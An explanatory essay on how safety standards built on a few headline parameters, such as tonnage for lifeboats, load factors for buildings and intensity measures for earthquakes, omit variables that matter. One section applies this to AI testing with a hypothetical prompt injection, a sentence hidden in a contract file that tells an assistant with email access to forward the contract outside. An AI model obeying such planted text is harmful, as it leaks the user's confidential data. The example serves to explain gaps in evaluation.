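# Do safety standards built on a few headline parameters leave out variables that matter?

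## What is a headline parameter, and how can a standard miss a variable?

A safety *standard* is a published rule, code or guideline that sets out what a maker or operator must specify, test or achieve. Some are legally binding and others are voluntary. Most reduce a complicated hazard to a few numbers that an inspector can check, such as wind pressure for a building, tonnage for a ship or, in some AI rules, the computation used to train a model. A *headline parameter* is one of these numbers, on which the requirement or pass mark depends. Safety usually depends on other factors too, and an *omitted variable* is one that the standard does not specify, limit or test.

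Standards normally leave some variables out, and this is often sensible, since a rule with fifty inputs is hard to follow and harder to enforce. But it can be difficult to tell a harmless omission from a dangerous one. The British lifeboat rules in force in 1912 are a useful first case because they were at fault in several ways and a public inquiry examined them in detail after the Titanic sank.

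### The lifeboat table

The Board of Trade, the government department that then regulated merchant shipping, issued its table of boats in March 1894. According to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Board of Trade's Administration*, an owner looked up the ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its enclosed volume, to find the minimum number of boats under davits (the small cranes that lower a boat over the side) and the minimum total volume of those boats. The number of people aboard did not affect either minimum. Both rose with tonnage until the last row, "10,000 and upwards", where they stayed at 16 boats and 5,500 cubic feet whatever the size of the ship.

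Emigrant ships whose davit boats could not hold everyone also had to carry extra boats or rafts, but a large ship needed only enough to bring its total to one and three-quarter times the table's figure. That came to 9,625 cubic feet, or 962 places at ten cubic feet a person.

The Titanic measured 46,328 gross tons. The inquiry's full report, the British Government's *Loss of the Steamship 'Titanic'* (1912), lists her 20 boats, which had places for 1,178 people: 14 lifeboats for 65 each, two emergency boats for 40 each and four collapsible boats for 47 each. She was carrying 2,201 people and could lawfully have carried 3,547. The court found that she had complied with the rules, which she exceeded by more than 200 places.

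### Tonnage in place of people

A *proxy* is a quantity that people measure in place of the one they care about because it is easier to measure. Tonnage was a convenient proxy for the number of people aboard a ship because it stays the same from one voyage to the next, but it followed that number only loosely. The Carpathia, the liner that picked up the survivors, measured 13,600 tons and had about 1,065 people aboard that night, or 78 for every thousand tons, compared with 48 on the Titanic. Both ships fell in the last row of the table, with the same minimum number of boats under davits, although the Titanic carried twice as many people.

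Officials knew that a ship's tonnage was only a loose guide to how many passengers it carried. An advisory subcommittee that reviewed the table in 1911 noted that passenger numbers need not rise in proportion to tonnage, especially above 10,000 tons (British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*). The subcommittee took this as a reason to extend the table only modestly, and did not conclude that the rule should count passengers.

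The rules used another proxy, measuring a boat's capacity as length times breadth times depth. Deck space was short and boatbuilders quoted prices by the foot of length, so, according to the inquiry's *Construction of Ship's Boats*, the easiest way to reach the required volume was to build deeper boats. Depth adds volume without adding much room to sit, and it can spoil the boat's form. According to the inquiry's *Ship's Boats*, the Board's own officers considered form the chief factor in a boat's value for saving life, and judged a large proportion of boats unsafe with anything near the number of people for which they measured. By rewarding volume, the rules gave builders a reason to add it in ways that made it a worse measure of how many people a boat could safely carry. The 1911 subcommittee responded by proposing another parameter, a limit on depth of 44 per cent of breadth.

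### A range that ended too early

The *domain of validity* of a standard is the range of conditions under which its rule has been shown to hold. When the Board drew up the table, the largest emigrant steamer afloat was the Lucania, of 12,952 tons, so ending the table with a row that began at 10,000 tons made some sense. But the words "and upwards" extended that row to ships of any larger size, including ones far bigger than the Board had in mind. A vessel three and a half times the size of the Lucania therefore passed under the same row, whereas an upper limit would have excluded it and prompted someone to reconsider the rule.

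The same thing had happened under the Passengers Act of 1855. A committee pointed out in 1886 that the Act never required boats for more than 216 people, even on a ship with 1,200 aboard.

Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry why he had left the table alone. He said that Atlantic travel had an excellent record, newer ships were stronger and had better watertight compartments, the companies had agreed on safer routes, and wireless had arrived. He thought sixteen boats, plus the supplementary ones, were as many as a crew could handle quickly, and said owners were already exceeding the minimum voluntarily. Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, saw "much force" in these arguments but found that they did not excuse eighteen years without a revision. Chalmers was also defending a rule about tonnage by citing compartments, routes and wireless, none of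 which the table required.

Extending the scale to larger ships would not by itself have fixed the proxy. In February 1911 the Board's principal ship surveyor, Mr Archer, drafted a longer scale under which a ship of the Titanic's size would have needed 24,937 cubic feet of boats, enough for everyone aboard on the night she sank but not for everyone she was allowed to carry. The subcommittee's version, a few months later, also covered the largest ships but required far less boat space. It would have allowed a ship with wireless and efficient watertight compartments to sail with boat places for 830 people. Where the inquiry gave no number of people, the figures below are calculated from boat volume at ten cubic feet a person.

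| Boat places for a ship of the Titanic's size | People |
|---|---|
| 1894 table alone | 550 |
| 1894 table with the emigrant-ship addition | 962 |
| Subcommittee's longer table, with its exemption | 830 |
| Subcommittee's longer table, without the exemption | 1,452 |
| Archer's scale, with his reduction for compartments | 1,750 |
| Archer's scale, without the reduction | 2,493 |
| *Places the Titanic carried* | *1,178* |
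| *People aboard* | *2,201* |
| *People she could lawfully carry* | *3,547* |

### Variables that were not there at all

Even a table that counted people and had no upper limit would have ensured only that there were boats. The rules did not cover launching them. Lord Mersey found no statutory requirement for boat drills. The Titanic's crew had held no proper drill, and some had not looked at the lists assigning them to boats. When the order came to uncover the boats, about 25 minutes after the collision, there were, on average, no more than three deck hands for each one. One lifeboat with 65 places left with 27 people. Lord Mersey calculated that about 652 people got away in the boats, filling a little over half of the available places.

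Drills would not have closed the whole gap. Many passengers refused to leave a ship that still seemed safer than a small boat 65 feet above the water, and some hoped for rescue by a ship whose lights they could see. But drills could have corrected some officers' mistaken fear that a full boat might buckle as it was lowered. The crew was still working on the last two collapsibles when the ship sank, so Chalmers had a point that extra boats without extra trained hands might have achieved little. Even if every boat had left full, though, 1,023 people would still have had no place.

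The inquiry's *Recommendations* dealt with each separately. They called for the number of boat places to be based on the number of people, not tonnage, and for everyone to have a place unless the Board judged this impracticable. They also called for crew who had to make up a shortage of deck hands to be tested in boat work, and for drills to be held at least once a week.

### When one variable changes the effect of another

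Three years later the Lusitania, another British liner, sank after a German submarine torpedoed it. The ship had more than enough boats, with 2,605 places for 1,959 people, according to the Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Lifeboats and Life-Saving Appliances*. Yet 1,198 people died, according to the inquiry's *Report on Loss of the "Lusitania" (S.S.)*. The ship sank within twenty minutes of the first alarm, while still moving through the water. It leaned so far to starboard that the crew could not properly launch the boats on the port side, according to the inquiry's *Launching of the Life-Boats*.

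Two variables *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Each additional lifeboat adds usable places on an upright ship with an hour to spare, but a lifeboat on the high side of a badly listing ship may add none. A standard can specify the number of lifeboats correctly and still mislead if they are much less useful in conditions it doesn't specify.

### What the 1914 convention changed

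Governments signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) in January 1914, and Marine Review (1914), an American trade journal, printed its terms. Article XL prohibited a ship from carrying more people at any point in its voyage than it had places for in lifeboats and rafts. This largely replaced tonnage with a count of the people aboard, which removed the upper limit on the number of places required. Marine Review also described a table that still used a measure of ship size, length, to set the minimum number of davits and a minimum boat capacity.

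The new rules covered some of what the old ones had left out. Ships with fifty or more people aboard had to carry radio. The British bill to carry out the convention (Hansard, 1914) let the Board of Trade make rules on manning the boats, certificates for lifeboatmen, musters and drills.

The First World War kept the convention from coming into force, according to *History of life-saving appliances requirements* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (1914) lists it as in force from 1 July 1915, but Phillips and Sirkar (2012), in *The International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1914*, explain that this was only the intended date.

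### Fixing the means or fixing the result

The 1894 table was a *prescriptive* standard, which means it specified the equipment, in this case how many boats a ship had to carry and of what volume. A *performance-based* standard specifies the result and allows any means of achieving it. For lifeboats, it might require a crew to get everyone off the ship within a stated time, at a stated angle of list, with any equipment they choose. Modern maritime rules are largely prescriptive but allow some performance-based alternatives. According to the IMO, a 1983 code of practice lets a novel life-saving appliance depart from the detailed requirements if it is at least as safe.

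Performance-based rules avoid writing an old design into law, but they can still omit variables. Someone has to show that a design meets the rule, usually with a test, and a test covers only certain conditions. An emigration officer inspected the Titanic's lifeboats at Southampton, where crews lowered two of the twenty to the water. He correctly certified the boats as satisfactory, but he had not tested whether a crew could fill and launch all of them at night from a sinking ship.

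### The same faults in a test of an AI model

Tests of AI systems raise the same problem. A language *model* is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces text in response to text. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in that learning, and some AI rules use it as a headline parameter. A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. *Context length* is the number of tokens a model has available when it responds, and the *context window* is the maximum length it accepts.

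A model on its own only produces text. *Tool access* means the outside functions it can call, such as a browser, a code interpreter or an email account. The *scaffold*, which some sources call a harness, is the software around the model that splits up tasks, calls the tools and controls what stays in the context. The *inference budget* is how much computation the model may use on a task, usually counted in tokens. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that the model declines to carry out. The *evaluation configuration* is the full set of test conditions: model version, context length, tools, scaffold, budget, safeguards and scoring.

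Suppose a developer tests an office assistant on five hundred single questions, each a line or two long, and gives it no tools. Some are requests for help with fraud. The assistant refuses nearly all of those and passes. An office then gives it a 300-page contract file to summarise and an email account for sending the summary round.

The refusal rate was only a proxy for what the office cares about, which is whether the assistant does harm. An assistant can do harm without anyone making a harmful request. The test also covered only short contexts. Its questions were a few dozen tokens each, while the contract file is well over a hundred thousand. If the test report gave the length of the questions, a careful buyer could see that the new use lies outside the domain of validity. If it did not, context length was an omitted variable, and the buyer has no warning. The test did not cover tool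 access at all.

Suppose someone has slipped a sentence into page 212 of the file that instructs the reader to forward the whole contract to an outside address. If the system has no email account, the worst outcome is an odd line in the summary. If it has an email account but receives only the user's own short questions, it doesn't encounter the instruction. If it has the account and reads the file, it may forward the contract. A test could catch this only if it combined long documents with access to email.

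## How do standards bodies decide which parameters to specify?

The American standard for loads on buildings is a useful example of how parameters are chosen, because the engineers who rewrote its central rule published their reasoning and their compromises. In June 1980 the US National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, issued a proposal by Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell for American National Standard A58. The standard was voluntary, but local building authorities could make such standards binding by adopting them.

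Until the 1960s, engineers calculated the stress in each part of a building and kept it below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the material gives way. A limit of 60 per cent, for example, means a safety factor of 5/3. According to Ellingwood's history for NIST, *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, that factor was a value judgement based on experience, and no one knew how likely such a structure was to fail. Ellingwood thought such judgement worked well as long as technology changed slowly enough for committees to learn from experience, which is truer of steel beams than of AI models.

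### From ways of failing to a formula

The work begins with a list of *limit states*, the ways a structure can become unfit for use. The Bureau's list had two parts. The first covered collapse: a building can overturn or slide, a member can break or buckle, a local failure can spread, or the whole frame can become unstable. The second covered loss of use through sagging, cracking or vibration. For an ordinary building, the standards committee draws up the list and sets the required level of safety, and the designer only checks the relevant items. The 1980 proposal covered only collapse because it was mainly meant to protect the public from physical harm. This decision, made before any equations were written, left sagging and vibration out of its load factors.

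In *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*, Ton Vrouwenvelder, a Dutch specialist in structural reliability, says that committees follow a similar sequence for most structural codes, in which they roughly assess the consequences of each kind of failure, set a minimum level of reliability and translate it into factors that designers can use.

That translation needs a load model and a resistance model. The load model turns a building's use and surroundings into forces. *Dead load* is the weight of the building, *live load* is mainly the weight of people and furniture, and wind, snow and earthquakes add further loads. For wind and snow, A58 already used the load with a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in any one year.

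The resistance model predicts how much a part can carry. The Bureau's team usually multiplied the handbook strength by three ratios, which compared real materials with their specification, real dimensions with the drawings, and test results with theory. For a common type of steel beam, these averaged 1.05, 1.00 and 1.02. The team therefore represented all the variation in materials, dimensions and theory with two numbers, a mean strength about 7 per cent above the handbook figure and a standard deviation of 13 per cent of that mean.

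The designer doesn't see even those two. Designers get quantities to look up or measure, such as floor area, beam dimensions and the specified strength of the steel, along with some fixed factors. *Load factors*, usually above one, increase expected loads, and *resistance factors*, below one, reduce calculated strength. The Bureau's main rule for floors was 1.2 times the dead load plus 1.6 times the live load. A beam that carries 50 units of each must have a reduced strength of at least 140. The extra 40 units are part of its *safety margin*, the capacity that a standard requires beyond the expected demand.

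### The reliability index

To choose the factors, a committee needs a measure of how safe a design is. Suppose that a part's resistance, R, and the load on it, S, are independent and both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The part fails if R is less than S. Its *reliability index*, β, is

β = (mean R − mean S) / √(variance R + variance S)

The reliability index, β, is the average gap between resistance and load, measured in standard deviations of that gap. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

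Suppose a beam has a mean resistance of 200 with a standard deviation of 20, and its load has a mean of 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The gap between the means is 100. The variances, 400 and 225, add up to 625, which has a square root of 25. So β is 100/25, or 4.0, and the probability of failure is about 3 in 100,000.

A reliability figure means little without the period it covers. EN 1990, the European structural standard that sets the basis for the other Eurocodes, has a target β of 3.8 over 50 years, or 4.7 over one year, for buildings with ordinary consequences of failure, according to Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*. These are almost the same target, because an annual failure probability of about 1.3 in a million adds up to roughly 7 in 100,000 over 50 years. The beam above passes if S is the heaviest load in 50 years, but if S is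 the heaviest load in one year, it falls short and would need a mean resistance of 217.5 with the same standard deviations.

The formula is exact only for variables that follow a bell curve. Extreme winds and floor loads do not, so the Bureau's team used an iterative method that approximates other distributions. Even then, they called the resulting probabilities "notional" where the true distributions were uncertain. They regarded β as a way to compare designs and did not claim that it predicted how many buildings would collapse.

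### Calibration to buildings that already exist

Because no formula gives the right value of β, standards bodies usually choose it by *calibration*, which means setting a standard's numbers so that known designs or data reach a chosen level of safety. The Bureau's team calculated β for parts designed under 1970s codes and found values from 1.5 for some metal parts in tension to more than 7 for certain masonry walls, with many beams and columns between 2.5 and 3.0. They took their main targets from that middle range because the profession generally considered those designs satisfactory. The probabilities below are calculated from β with the bell-curve formula.

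| Target over 50 years | β | Notional chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| US proposal: dead load with live load or snow | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| US proposal: dead load, live load and wind | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| US proposal: dead load, live load and earthquake | 1.75 | 1 in 25 |
| EN 1990: lower consequences | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| EN 1990: ordinary consequences | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| EN 1990: higher consequences | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |

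The European and American targets come from different statistics and different existing designs, and a change in either can alter β without making any building stronger. The targets therefore don't show that ordinary European buildings are nineteen times as safe as American ones.

Standards bodies still commonly calibrate to past practice. Vrouwenvelder's timeline shows no formal targets in codes before 1970, and he lists agreement with earlier codes among the grounds for modern ones, along with economy, human safety and the environment. A good argument for this approach is that many standing buildings have already withstood conditions that no one thought to model, while a target derived from theory alone has not been tested in this way. The Bureau's team also thought that codes should change cautiously, and wanted the new rules to produce much the same buildings overall.

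After setting the targets, the team calculated two values for each mix of loads: the resistance that would meet the target exactly and the resistance that a fixed set of factors would require. They chose factors that kept the squared differences between the two small, giving more weight to the mixes they thought most common. The weights were their own best estimates, supported by little survey data. More factors would have brought the rule closer to the target across all the cases, but the team also wanted a rule simple enough for everyday use.

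### How a missing variable gets a value

A variable left out of the equations still affects the buildings used for calibration. If those buildings were satisfactory partly because of it, the target includes a hidden allowance for its usual value.

The Bureau, for example, kept a lower target β for wind than for gravity loads because experience suggested that it was good enough. Existing buildings had a lower calculated β under wind, yet they didn't seem to have any more trouble. One possible reason was that cladding, a building's outer skin, took some of the wind load and members of the frame helped one another. The equations did not directly include either effect. If cladding did help, the wind target of 2.5 assumes about as much help from it as buildings of that period typically had.

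Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a committee studies a group of frames with the same standard deviations as the beam above. It calculates a mean resistance of 162.5 against a mean load of 100, so β is 2.5. But each building also has brick walls, which the equations leave out, that add 25 units of resistance. The true β is therefore 3.5, and about 2 buildings in 10,000 fail. The committee sees this excellent record and adopts 2.5 as its target. Some years later, a designer meets that target exactly with a frame behind light glass cladding that adds no strength. About 6 in 1,000 of these buildings will fail, more than 25 times the old rate, even though they all comply with the standard. Leaving out the walls can also waste money, since an owner whose walls are unusually stiff pays for steel that the building doesn't need.

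Something similar happened with sagging and vibration. The old stress limits were rules about strength, but by keeping stresses low they also kept most floors stiff enough, given the materials in use before 1950. According to the Bureau, engineers had to check many more structures separately for sagging, cracking and vibration once high-strength steel, stronger concrete and lighter structures came into use. The old limits had worked for floors partly because of a property of the older materials that the limits did not specify.

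Drafters can at least write such assumptions down. UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990*, an extract from a draft of the new Eurocode published by the Italian standards body, lists several. The design rules assume that skilled people build the structure from the specified materials under adequate supervision, and that the owner maintains the building and uses it as its designer intended. None of these assumptions appears as a number in a strength calculation, and listing them doesn't make them true. But a designer who knows that maintenance will be poor can see from the list that the rules don't fit the building, whereas someone planning a glass tower gets no such warning from the Bureau's wind target.

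### Why the list stays short

Many useful variables are hard to measure. The Bureau's team said that many of the effects that might explain the good record under wind could not be turned into "rationally definable quantities". Workmanship can't be measured directly, so the calculation for one typical brick wall used a proxy, whether anyone had inspected the work. Without inspection, β fell from 7.4 to 4.7.

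Even where a quantity is measurable in principle, the data may not exist. The most detailed method the team considered for combining loads required data on how often each load changed and how often it was absent. Load surveys seldom recorded this, and the results were sensitive to the guesses the team would have had to make instead. They chose a simpler rule, which assumes that one load reaches its lifetime peak while the others stay at everyday levels. They knew this could be unsafe if two loads came close to their peaks together. They also turned down promising but unproven models of loads and materials, on the principle that a standard should rest on thoroughly validated ones. That principle is sensible, but it can keep an important variable out of a standard because no one has studied it enough.

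Extra variables also take up designers' time. For a building with dead, live, wind and snow loads, the team counted 32 possible load combinations under a European model code, 14 under the Canadian method and four under the simplified American one. *Target Reliability*, part of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), notes that quality assurance and inspection raise costs but normally reduce uncertainty, and concludes that it is difficult to give general rules for balancing the two.

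Vrouwenvelder uses a simple economic model that adds the cost of making a structure stronger to the expected cost of its failure. The failure probability with the lowest total cost is higher when extra strength is expensive and lower when failure is expensive. By the same reasoning, it is better to leave a variable out of a standard if measuring it costs more than the harm it would prevent, but a committee can only make that comparison for variables it has thought of.

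A shared short list of parameters also makes designs comparable. Steel, concrete and timber each had their own standards committees, and NIST's history describes a risk that the committees would write incompatible load rules, even though most buildings mix materials. In theory each material should have had different load factors, but the Bureau's team chose common ones to avoid confusion in design offices, and left each committee to adjust its own resistance factors.

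Standards are easier to enforce when they specify quantities that an inspector can check on site or on a drawing, such as the depth limit proposed for lifeboats in 1911. Similarly, a building code may set a maximum slenderness for a part and count any part within that limit as stiff enough, instead of making the designer calculate how far it will sag. An inspector can test a sample of concrete against its specified strength, but cannot observe a failure probability of 1 in 740.

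### What a committee will accept

A committee then has to approve the numbers. The A58 committee included researchers, building-code groups, industry, professional organisations and trade associations. Approval required a consensus of those substantially concerned, after affected parties had had a chance to comment. European practice is broadly similar. A technical committee of CEN, the European standards body, produced *Eurocode* (2020), a draft of the new EN 1990, and CEN sent it to its national members for comment. Malaysia, which adopted the earlier version, uses committees with a balance of producers, users and consumers, according to Standards Malaysia's *Eurocode* (2010).

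The American team considered likely objections when it set its numbers, before any vote. It calculated a dead-load factor of about 1.10, lower than in any standard it knew of, but chose 1.2 because it doubted that the profession would accept the lower figure. It also used one factor for both live load and snow to keep the rule simple. One of its six criteria for comparing ways of expressing resistance was designers' familiarity with the method, and on that point the team noted that an American concrete committee had rejected the European approach in 1963.

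Wind loads were more contentious. The team could have raised the wind factors to match the safety level for gravity loads, or asked the profession to justify the difference. They saw arguments for and against each option, so they kept the existing level and left the question to "a profession-wide debate". It was reasonable for four engineers not to decide this on their own, but their proposal therefore included an unexplained difference in safety.

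According to NIST's history, the project would probably have failed if anyone but the Bureau's building centre had managed it, because people saw the centre as representing structural engineers at large and not one interest group. Ellingwood led the project and wrote that account, so it is not neutral, but the outcome is consistent with it. The factors entered A58 in 1982 and were essentially unchanged in the 1998 edition of its successor.

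The Eurocodes deal with disagreement by leaving some values to each country. BSI's *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2002), the British edition, calls these Nationally Determined Parameters. *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990* (Croce, Formichi and Landi, 2022) explains that countries can also choose among three formulas for combining loads. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, calculated how reliable these choices made individual structural members under a typical mix of loads. Although the same European standard, with a target reliability index of 3.8 for ordinary buildings, covers all of them, the index ranged from 2.9 for a composite floor slab under Latvia's rules to 6.8 for a masonry wall under Britain's. Different materials and uses account for some of that range, and a whole structure is normally more reliable than any one member,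 so the JRC considered the general level good.

Not all committees calibrate the way the Bureau did. According to Slobbe's *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (2022), researchers on the Eurocode committees for particular materials still do not generally use reliability-based calibration, probably because they find it too complex. The newer Eurocodes give them more guidance, but *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes a continuing discussion about both the target levels and the load factors.

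## When does a missing variable make a standard unsafe?

Leaving a variable out of a standard is safe if any of four things is true. The variable may have little effect, as paint has little effect on the strength of a beam. It may rise and fall with something the standard does specify, so that a limit on one also limits the other. It may stay within the range it had in the calibration data, so that the target already allows for it, as the American wind target may have allowed for cladding. Or the safety margin may be large enough to cover its effect.

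Paint will continue to have little effect on beams, but other omitted variables may not keep their old range or their link to a specified variable. Both depend on what people build and how they use it, which can change without anyone amending the standard.

### When the link between two variables changes

Suppose that some harm, y, depends on a specified variable, x, and an omitted one, z:

y = β0 + β1x + β2z

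Here the βs are ordinary coefficients, not the reliability index. β1 is how much y rises when x rises by one unit and z stays constant. If z tends to rise by δ for each unit increase in x, a regression of y on x alone will give a slope of β1 + β2δ. Statisticians call the extra term, β2δ, *omitted-variable bias*.

On an invented bridge, each lorry causes a stress of 10 + 2x + 3z, where x is the lorry's length in metres and z is its load in tonnes. Length matters a little by itself because longer lorries are heavier even when empty. Lorries in this country happen to carry 2 tonnes for every metre of length, so a committee that measures only length finds that stress is 10 + 8x. The bridge can take a stress of 90, so the committee limits lorries to 10 metres. The limit works well, since a 10-metre lorry carries 20 tonnes and causes a stress of exactly 90.

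Some years later, hauliers switch to denser goods and carry 3 tonnes a metre. A legal 10-metre lorry now carries 30 tonnes and causes a stress of 120, a third more than the bridge can take. Of the 8 units in the committee's slope, 6 came from weight, and that figure was correct only while δ, the load per metre, was 2 tonnes. The committee's formula predicted stress well for the old fleet but estimated the effect of length poorly, and the committee could not have discovered this from the old data.

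### When two variables raise the risk together

In the bridge example an extra tonne does the same damage on a short lorry as on a long one. Interactions are more dangerous. Suppose that the chance, in per cent, that a storage tank fails during its life is

1 + 2x + 0.5z + 10xz

where x is pressure and z is corrosion, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard caps pressure at 1 and doesn't mention corrosion. The tanks in the calibration data were fairly new, with z around 0.1, so a tank at the pressure limit had a 4.05 per cent chance of failing. At a corrosion level of 0.9 the same tank, at the same legal pressure, has a 12.45 per cent chance.

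Corrosion would have looked unimportant to the committee. If z ranged only from 0.08 to 0.12 in its data, the risk at full pressure rose from 3.84 to 4.26 per cent across that range, while raising the pressure from lowest to highest added 3 percentage points. The committee would need records of roughly 35,000 tanks at each end of the range to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of corrosion at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With tanks at 0.1 and 0.9, it would need only about 165 of each. Testing corroded tanks at the lowest pressure would not have helped much, because raising z from 0.1 to 0.9 there adds only 0.4 points.

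The committee could still protect the public without mentioning corrosion, but it would have to lower the pressure cap to about 0.24, at which even a badly corroded tank has a 4.05 per cent risk. Owners of clean tanks would then give up three-quarters of their working pressure to guard against corrosion that their tanks don't have.

### How much a safety margin can absorb

The beam described earlier had a mean resistance of 200, a mean load of 100 and a reliability index of 4.0. Suppose its owner puts equipment on the roof that adds a steady load of 30, a kind of load the standard doesn't list. The gap between mean resistance and mean load falls from 100 to 70. The combined standard deviation is still 25, so the index falls to 2.8, and the probability of failure rises about eighty-fold, from 3 in 100,000 to 1 in 390. If the new load also varies, with a standard deviation of 10, the index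 falls to 2.6 and the probability of failure is nearly 150 times its original value.

With a steady extra load of 5, the index would be 3.8, which is exactly the European target for ordinary buildings over 50 years. So this beam can carry an unlisted load of 5 and still meet the target, but not one of 30. A beam that only just met the target without the extra load would miss it with even 5 added. The margin is there to cover variation in strength and in the listed loads, and an unlisted load uses up the same margin.

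### The earthquake engineers' test

These examples were easy because the full equation was known. Earthquake engineers have worked on the harder case of finding out whether one number captures enough of a complicated event. An earthquake recording is a long, irregular trace of ground acceleration. Engineers usually summarise it with an *intensity measure*, such as peak acceleration, and use that to predict how far a building will sway.

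Luco and Cornell (2007), in *Structure-specific scalar intensity measures for near-source and ordinary earthquake ground motions*, compared such measures on two criteria. (Allin Cornell was one of the four engineers behind the 1980 load factors.) A measure is *efficient* if buildings respond in much the same way to different earthquakes that have the same value of it. It is *sufficient* if, once you know its value, other properties of the earthquake, such as its magnitude or distance, no longer help to predict the damage. In symbols, with D for damage, I for the intensity measure and w for any other property:

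P(D | I, w) = P(D | I)

Luco and Cornell ran computer models of three buildings through sets of recorded earthquakes and used regression to test several measures of how strong the shaking was. One measure was relatively efficient for all three buildings, meaning it predicted their response with little scatter. It was also relatively sufficient, meaning that knowing the earthquake's magnitude and distance added little to the prediction. Both results held for ordinary earthquakes and for shaking recorded close to the fault.

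Jalayer, Beck and Zareian (2012), in *Information-Based Relative Sufficiency of Some Alternative Ground Motion Intensity Measures*, called full sufficiency "an extremely strong condition" that no single number, or short list of numbers, is likely to meet. They proposed instead to compare measures by how much more information, in bits, one provides than another. For a seven-storey concrete hotel in Van Nuys, California, they compared peak ground acceleration with *spectral acceleration*, which reflects how strongly the ground shakes a simple structure that sways at the same rate as the building. In a first estimate from 30 recordings, peak acceleration provided 1.33 bits less information about the building's movement. This means that, for a typical recording, predictions based on spectral acceleration assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the movement that occurred. They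 warned that this estimate might be crude, because the recordings were not a random sample of the earthquakes that could strike the site.

Spectral acceleration also leaves something out. Baker and Cornell (2005), in *A vector-valued ground motion intensity measure consisting of spectral acceleration and epsilon*, tested this using a computer model of the same hotel and 40 Californian recordings. They scaled all the recordings to the same spectral acceleration, ran the model, and looked for any remaining pattern in the results. They repeated this at a range of shaking strengths.

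Distance from the earthquake made no detectable difference to how far the building swayed, although the recordings came only from 6 to 36 kilometres away. Magnitude had a weak effect. The strongest predictor was *epsilon*. This is the number of standard deviations by which the shaking at the building's own rate of sway exceeds the level expected from an earthquake of that size at that distance. Changing epsilon from 0 to 1.5 typically altered the predicted sway by 34 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for changing the magnitude by half a unit.

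Of two earthquakes with the same spectral acceleration, the one with the higher epsilon tends to do less damage, because its shaking tends to peak at the building's own rate of sway and be weaker at other rates. Those other rates matter because a tall building also vibrates at faster rates, and a damaged one softens and sways more slowly.

In this case, leaving out epsilon led engineers to overestimate the damage, which is the safer error. Rare, very strong shaking nearly always has a high epsilon, but engineers commonly represented it by scaling up ordinary recordings, whose average epsilon is about zero. Baker and Cornell calculated collapse rates for 16 model structures with and without epsilon. Including it lowered the rate in 15 of them, by between 5 and 99 per cent, and the other structure was not predicted to collapse either way. Owners who relied on the simpler method might have paid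 for strength they didn't need. Engineers would have underestimated the damage if they had used recordings with a higher epsilon than the earthquakes they were planning for.

A measure can also pass the test and still fail later. Length would have passed in the old lorry fleet, where load was always twice the length and so added no information. According to Burton (2022), typical tests of sufficiency also check only for straight-line relationships and ignore interactions among the earthquake's other properties. A regression on magnitude and distance separately could miss an effect that occurs only in large, distant earthquakes.

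Rudman et al. (2024) note in *The impact of the choice of intensity measure and seismic demand model* that the choice of intensity measure should ideally have little effect on the estimated risk, provided that the measure is sufficient and there are enough recordings. So if two measures give very different risks for the same building, at least one may be leaving out something important.

### Finding interactions with Sobol indices

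*Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, are a more general way to look for interactions. They divide up the variance of an outcome among the inputs that cause it. To find the *first-order index* of corrosion in the tank example, an analyst fixes corrosion at one value, averages the risk over all pressures, and repeats this for other levels of corrosion. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance of the risk, is the first-order index:

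S = Var(E[y | z]) / Var(y)

The *total index* also counts corrosion's interactions with everything else. With only two inputs, it is whatever share of the variance pressure can't account for by itself:

T = 1 − Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

A gap between the two indices means the variable interacts with another. The table gives the results of both formulas for the tanks, assuming that pressure and corrosion are independent and that every value in the stated range is equally likely.

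| Share of the variance in risk | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, with corrosion from 0 to 1 | 56% | 65% |
| Corrosion, with corrosion from 0 to 1 | 35% | 44% |
| Pressure, with corrosion from 0.08 to 0.12 | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Corrosion, with corrosion from 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Over the full range, the interaction accounts for nearly a tenth of the variance. In other systems the interaction can account for all of the variance, so a variable with a first-order index of zero can still matter a great deal. This happens when raising z makes things worse at high x and better by the same amount at low x, so an engineer who averaged over x would see no effect from z.

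The two halves of the table use the same equation and differ only in the range of corrosion, but corrosion's total index falls from 44 per cent in the top half to less than 1 in the bottom half. So an analyst who takes the ranges from the calibration data will repeat the committee's mistake even with this method. The method also needs a model, or a system that someone can run at many settings, and it can't assess a variable that nobody has thought to include. Because it measures variance, it may give little weight to a rare condition that causes a disaster.

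### The case for fewer inputs

A longer list of variables is not always better. In many systems a few factors account for most of the risk, partly because the squares of the standard deviations add when sources of variation are independent. The beam's resistance and load had standard deviations of 20 and 15, which combine to 25. Adding a third independent source with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 raises the combined figure only to 25.5. The reliability index falls from 4.0 to 3.9 and the chance of failure rises by about 40 per cent, whereas the roof equipment raised it eighty-fold. A committee with limited time should therefore concentrate on the roof equipment.

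There is also a statistical argument that leaving out a variable can improve predictions even when the variable really matters. A committee has to estimate each coefficient from data, and with few data the estimate may be badly wrong. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) sets out the condition for a linear model. For a single variable it comes down to this: leaving z out gives better predictions on average if

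σ² > n × β2² × s²

where σ is the standard deviation of the random noise in y, n is the number of observations, and s is the standard deviation of the part of z that x doesn't explain.

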